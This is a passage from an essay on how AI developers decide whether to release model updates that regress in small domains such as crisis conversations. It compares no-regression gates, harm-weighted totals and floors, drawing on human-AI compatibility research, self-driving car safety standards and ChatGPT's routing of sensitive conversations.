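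Part of the answer is that a developer that has already reached 96 can't easily argue that 88 is the best anyone could expect. Existing products serve as a baseline in other industries too. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists "generally at least as good as", or GAMAB, among the widely used rules for accepting a new system. "Generally" allows losses in some parts, though, so GAMAB is closer to judging the total than to setting a gate in every domain.

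### Users who know what the old model gets wrong

The predecessor also matters because users have learned when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor may now make worse decisions because she still trusts the software for those patients.

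Bansal and colleagues tested this with an online game. Paid workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Workers who accepted Marvin's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead pay for a guaranteed correct answer, for a net reward of zero. Marvin's errors followed a pattern, such as always being wrong about blue squares, so workers could learn when to ignore it.

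Halfway through 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85% for some workers. These workers earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error, but when it did, they earned less than workers whose Marvin had not been updated.

Out of 100 objects, a worker who has learned the old pattern accepts 80 correct recommendations and earns 320 cents. Suppose the new version makes 15 errors, all on objects where the old one was right. If the worker keeps the same habits, 15 of the 80 accepted recommendations are wrong, and the worker earns only 20 cents.

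Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern. In a hospital, though, learning it could involve mistakes with real patients.

The researchers also measured compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. They trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The classifiers trained on more data performed better in every case, but compatibility was only 40% to 76%. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance and then with larger losses.

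This evidence supports a preference for stable behaviour, but it also shows that per-domain gates can miss a harmful update. Marvin's overall score rose from 80% to 85%, so a no-regression rule on that score would have passed the update. Protecting what users have learned requires comparing individual answers, or narrow groups of them, before and after an update.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with language models. Their errors are harder for users to learn, partly because their answers vary. The problem could still arise with agents. A user who had learned that GPT-6 Astra mentions missing files might have stopped checking for them, and would then be less likely to notice when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention one. The problem matters less for a person in a first crisis, who has probably never tested how the chatbot handles one.

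### Where one domain ends and another begins

The result of a per-domain test also depends on how the developer divides up the domains. Suppose crisis conversations are a tenth of a broader "health" domain. If their score falls from 96 to 88 while the score for the other health conversations rises from 90 to 92, the overall health score still rises from 90.6 to 91.6. A developer who tests only health as a whole would miss a serious regression that a separate crisis test would show.

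Dividing the domains more finely causes the opposite problem. Judging by the compatibility scores, almost no update could pass if every prompt were its own domain. Summing harm over all conversations avoids both problems because the total doesn't depend on how the conversations are grouped.

An average of domain scores is no better than a gate in this respect. OpenAI's ranking of GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, changed with the choice of tests. To limit manipulation, a developer can set the domain boundaries before testing, based on factors such as how much harm a failure could do and who would suffer it. People can still reasonably disagree about whether teenagers in crisis need their own domain.

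### Gains and losses for different people

Economists call a change a **Pareto improvement** if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A **Kaldor-Hicks improvement** only requires that the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. A release that does more good than harm in total may be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but a programmer who saves an hour can't pass that benefit to someone who got a dangerous reply.

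The hypothetical update could help most users while harming a few. Suppose one crisis failure does as much harm as 50 ordinary failures. That is below the break-even weight of 64, so the update does more good than harm in total. But if 5% of users have all the crisis conversations, those conversations make up 20% of these users' total. In every 100 conversations, each of them avoids about 4 ordinary failures but has 1.6 more crisis failures, which do as much harm as 80 ordinary ones. The other 95% of users each avoid about 5 ordinary failures per 100 conversations and have no crisis failures.

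The best reply is that nobody knows in advance who will have a crisis. If everyone had the same risk, the update would improve everyone's prospects, and each user could rationally agree to it. But the risk varies between users. With the same weight of 50, the update is a bad bet for anyone who expects more than about 1.3% of their conversations to be crises, and some people with a history of depression could reasonably expect that.

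A developer releases many updates, so a user who loses from one may gain from the next. But if the developer repeatedly accepts losses in the same small domain, the people who rely on that domain will keep losing.

### Irreversible harm and uncertain weights

A developer can release a blocked model later, but it can't undo a death caused by releasing one. This is a good reason for caution when the harm of a release is uncertain and further testing could reveal it. However, keeping the old model can also cause irreversible harm. If the new model gives better advice about heart attacks but worse advice about suicide, irreversibility is a reason for caution about both releasing and blocking it, and the developer still has to compare how many people each choice would harm and how severely.

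That comparison requires harm weights, and nobody knows them well. A supporter of gates might say that a developer's decision about a suicide-related failure shouldn't depend on whether someone guessed a weight of 50 or 100. But a developer can still calculate with an uncertain weight, and the uncertainty often makes the result more cautious. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that a crisis failure is 10 times as bad as an ordinary one, but sees a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as bad. The expected weight is 109, which is high enough to block the update.

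Gates also require weighing, because someone has to choose the margin. Their advantage is that a team can easily check whether a gate was met. When a total depends on many uncertain weights, a team that wants to launch can usually find a defensible set of weights that supports launching.

### Small domains under pressure

Averages become more dangerous when developers train models to improve them. With the traffic weights in the hypothetical example, a gain of 0.02 points in coding makes up for a loss of one point in crisis conversations. Engineers judged by that average have almost no reason to protect the crisis score, and can unintentionally let it fall in one release after another.

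Harm weights would greatly reduce this problem, but only in domains the developer measures. A gate has the same limitation, and engineers can also train a model to pass the gate's test without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

### Why Rawls supports a floor

Rawls's difference principle can be used to argue for protecting a weak domain. According to the principle, people should judge a society's institutions by how well the worst-off person does under them. Applying it to software is a stretch, but the comparison is still useful.

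The difference principle concerns how well the worst-off are doing now, regardless of how well they did before. Suppose an update raises the score for self-harm conversations from 60 to 75 and lowers the score for harassment from 96 to 92. If the people in the self-harm conversations are the worst off, the principle favours the update, but a no-regression rule with a two-point margin blocks it. If the self-harm score stayed at 60 for years, the no-regression rule would never block a release over that score, but an absolute floor of 70 would.

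The worst-off people are not necessarily those in the lowest-scoring domain. A programmer whose chatbot fails on 20% of tasks is probably better off than a suicidal person whose chatbot fails in 12% of conversations. A Rawlsian floor should therefore depend on the consequences of failure, and can be much higher in one domain than in another.

A floor is also more moderate than the difference principle. Harsanyi imagined a doctor with two pneumonia patients and only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first patient is otherwise healthy, and the second has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, and Harsanyi thought this was clearly wrong. With a floor, the worst-off have priority only until they reach a minimum, and after that, larger benefits to others can count for more.

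### Positive risk balance for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a good test of these arguments because each death counts the same, so the total needs fewer arbitrary weights than it does for chatbots. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) that governments should license automated cars only if the cars are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a "positive balance of risks". Under this rule, unavoidable harm is no reason to keep the cars off the road if the balance is positive. The commission added that introducing them might be an ethical duty if they could prevent enough harm.

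The commission, however, put the protection of individuals above other utilitarian considerations and opposed sacrificing people who had no part in creating a risk. It thought programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered the risk to every road user "in equal measure". It compared this to vaccination, which can harm a few people but lowers everyone's risk beforehand. This resembles ex-ante Pareto, but "equal measure" is stricter. Taken literally, it would reject a program that cut the risk to pedestrians by 40% and to passengers by 60%.

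Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough, because it can hide a transfer of risk from one group to another. They quote Noah Goodall's example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. They also cite a 2020 European Commission report that recommends a no-regression rule for each group, under which no category of road user should face more harm than with human driving, even if total harm falls.

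Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme example in which robotaxis never kill their passengers but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, including 7,522 pedestrians in 2022. If pedestrian deaths tripled and all other deaths disappeared, the total would fall by roughly 17,400 a year, to about 22,600, even though about 15,000 more pedestrians would die.

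Koopman's prediction that the public would reject this outcome is plausible, but it doesn't prove that rejecting it would be right, since the people saved matter too. The ethical objection is stronger. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. A pedestrian may be exposed without riding in the car or having any say in how it drives. The paper also describes a subtler case, in which a car moves away from a large truck and closer to a small car because hitting the small car would do less damage overall. Its passengers become safer partly by shifting risk to people in smaller, cheaper vehicles.

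A chatbot user in crisis is somewhat different from a pedestrian, because the user may also benefit from the model's other improvements. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with a chatbot are more like pedestrians, so Koopman's objection applies most clearly to domains where a model's failures hurt people who don't use it.

Koopman and Widen also warn about a "risk subsidy". If a carmaker adds both automatic emergency braking and a self-driving system, the car may be safer than the average car on the road even if turning on the self-driving system makes it more dangerous, because the braking more than offsets the added risk. An AI developer could miss a similar increase in risk by comparing a new model that has extra filters with an old one that lacks them.

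Both the total and the group results are hard to verify. Koopman and Widen give a US rate of about one death per 74 million miles driven. If pedestrians account for about a fifth of deaths, one pedestrian dies roughly every 390 million miles, so a company needs about five times as much driving to learn as much about the risk to pedestrians. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but they may not predict deaths accurately.

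### How Waymo combines total and separate requirements

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reviews its system before safety-relevant software updates, expansions into new areas and changes of vehicle, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). The company's researchers describe the twelve criteria it uses in a paper, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. Some concern the quality of the company's processes, such as cybersecurity and the handling of known faults. Others measure how the car drives, including these five:

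| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts started by other road users, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, compared with set targets |
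| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores in groups of tests, and target rates for the most important rules |

The collision rate criterion is close to a positive risk balance, and the other four are meant to catch problems that it could hide. Waymo also compares predicted collision rates with those of earlier releases. In collision-avoidance tests, it uses different benchmarks for vehicles and for vulnerable road users. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) attributes this choice partly to the severe injuries that collisions with vulnerable road users can cause.

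Waymo sets targets for its twelve criteria before each review, but it doesn't treat them as independent gates. A committee of senior leaders considers all the results together and makes a recommendation to a Safety Board, which decides. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion has formal priority and that a single failing indicator seldom shows an unreasonable risk, though a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. They don't think anyone can yet add risks from such different sources into one reliable number.

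This process is more disciplined than choosing weights after seeing the results, but outsiders can't check how strict it is because the paper doesn't give the targets. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a stricter approach, in which an automated vehicle should meet both "global" limits on its overall risk and separate limits for particular scenarios.

Waymo can also approve a release with conditions. It can keep the new software out of dense fog, cap the fleet's total miles, give some cities fewer of those miles, or introduce the update gradually. Limiting miles reduces how many people a mistaken prediction can hurt, though it doesn't make each mile safer.

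### Rules between the two extremes

Several rules for AI models use the total but give some domains extra protection. The table applies them to three possible updates. Each has the same gains in coding, writing and general questions as the hypothetical update, but a different change in its crisis score.

| Rule | Crisis score 96 → 88 | Crisis score 96 → 95 | Crisis score 70 → 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
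| Harm-weighted total, crisis weight 50 | Release | Release | Release |
| Harm-weighted total, crisis weight 100 | Block | Release | Release |
| Crisis floor of 90, then the average | Block | Release | Block |
| Crises first, with a two-point margin, then the average | Block | Release | Release |
| Old model kept for crises | Release for other uses | Release for other uses | Not needed |

**A harm-weighted total** follows Harsanyi most closely, and it is the only one of these rules that can allow a moderate loss because a large benefit justifies it. Weights of 50 and 100 give different results for the largest loss, and the choice between them is well within the range of reasonable disagreement.

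**Floors plus an average** is close to what Koopman recommends for cars. He borrows the social scientist Herbert Simon's idea of "satisficing", which means looking for a solution that is good enough in every necessary respect instead of the best possible one. A car must meet every safety constraint, including one on overall risk. Once it does, Koopman sees no reason to delay it in the hope of making it perfect. The last column shows the drawback, which is that the floor blocks an improvement.

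**Priority for a few domains** means comparing the models first in the domains where failures are worst, and looking at the average only if the new model passes there. This keeps the number of gates small, so fewer good updates fail by chance. But the developer must know in advance which domains those are.

**Keeping the old model for the weak domain** can preserve most of the new model's gains without the loss in that domain. One way to do this is to deny the new model to some users or block some of its uses, as OpenAI did when it limited Astra's advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Such restrictions work well when people have to apply for access, but poorly for a user in crisis, because a crisis can come up in a conversation about homework.

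### Routing sensitive conversations in ChatGPT

The other way is routing, in which software chooses a model for each message. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would start sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

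Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system after GPT-4o users reacted strongly. He said that ChatGPT switches models temporarily, one message at a time, and tells users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder pointed out that the system he described was broader than the one OpenAI had announced, because it covered "sensitive or emotional topics" as well as acute distress.

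OpenAI was routing people to a model it considered safer, which wasn't necessarily an older one. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical example routed crises to its old model. If the router detected 90% of crisis conversations, the overall crisis score would be 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 88 = 95.2, a loss of less than one point. The router would need to detect at least 75% to keep the loss within two points. The true result could be worse, because the crises the router misses may also be the ones the new model handles badly.

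False alarms are likely to be common. If crises make up 1% of conversations and the router diverts 5% of the others, about 85% of the conversations it diverts will not be crises. Those users lose little if the old model is nearly as good, but they may resent a change of model they didn't choose, especially if they were only talking about a bad day. A router with fewer false alarms will usually miss more people who are in danger.
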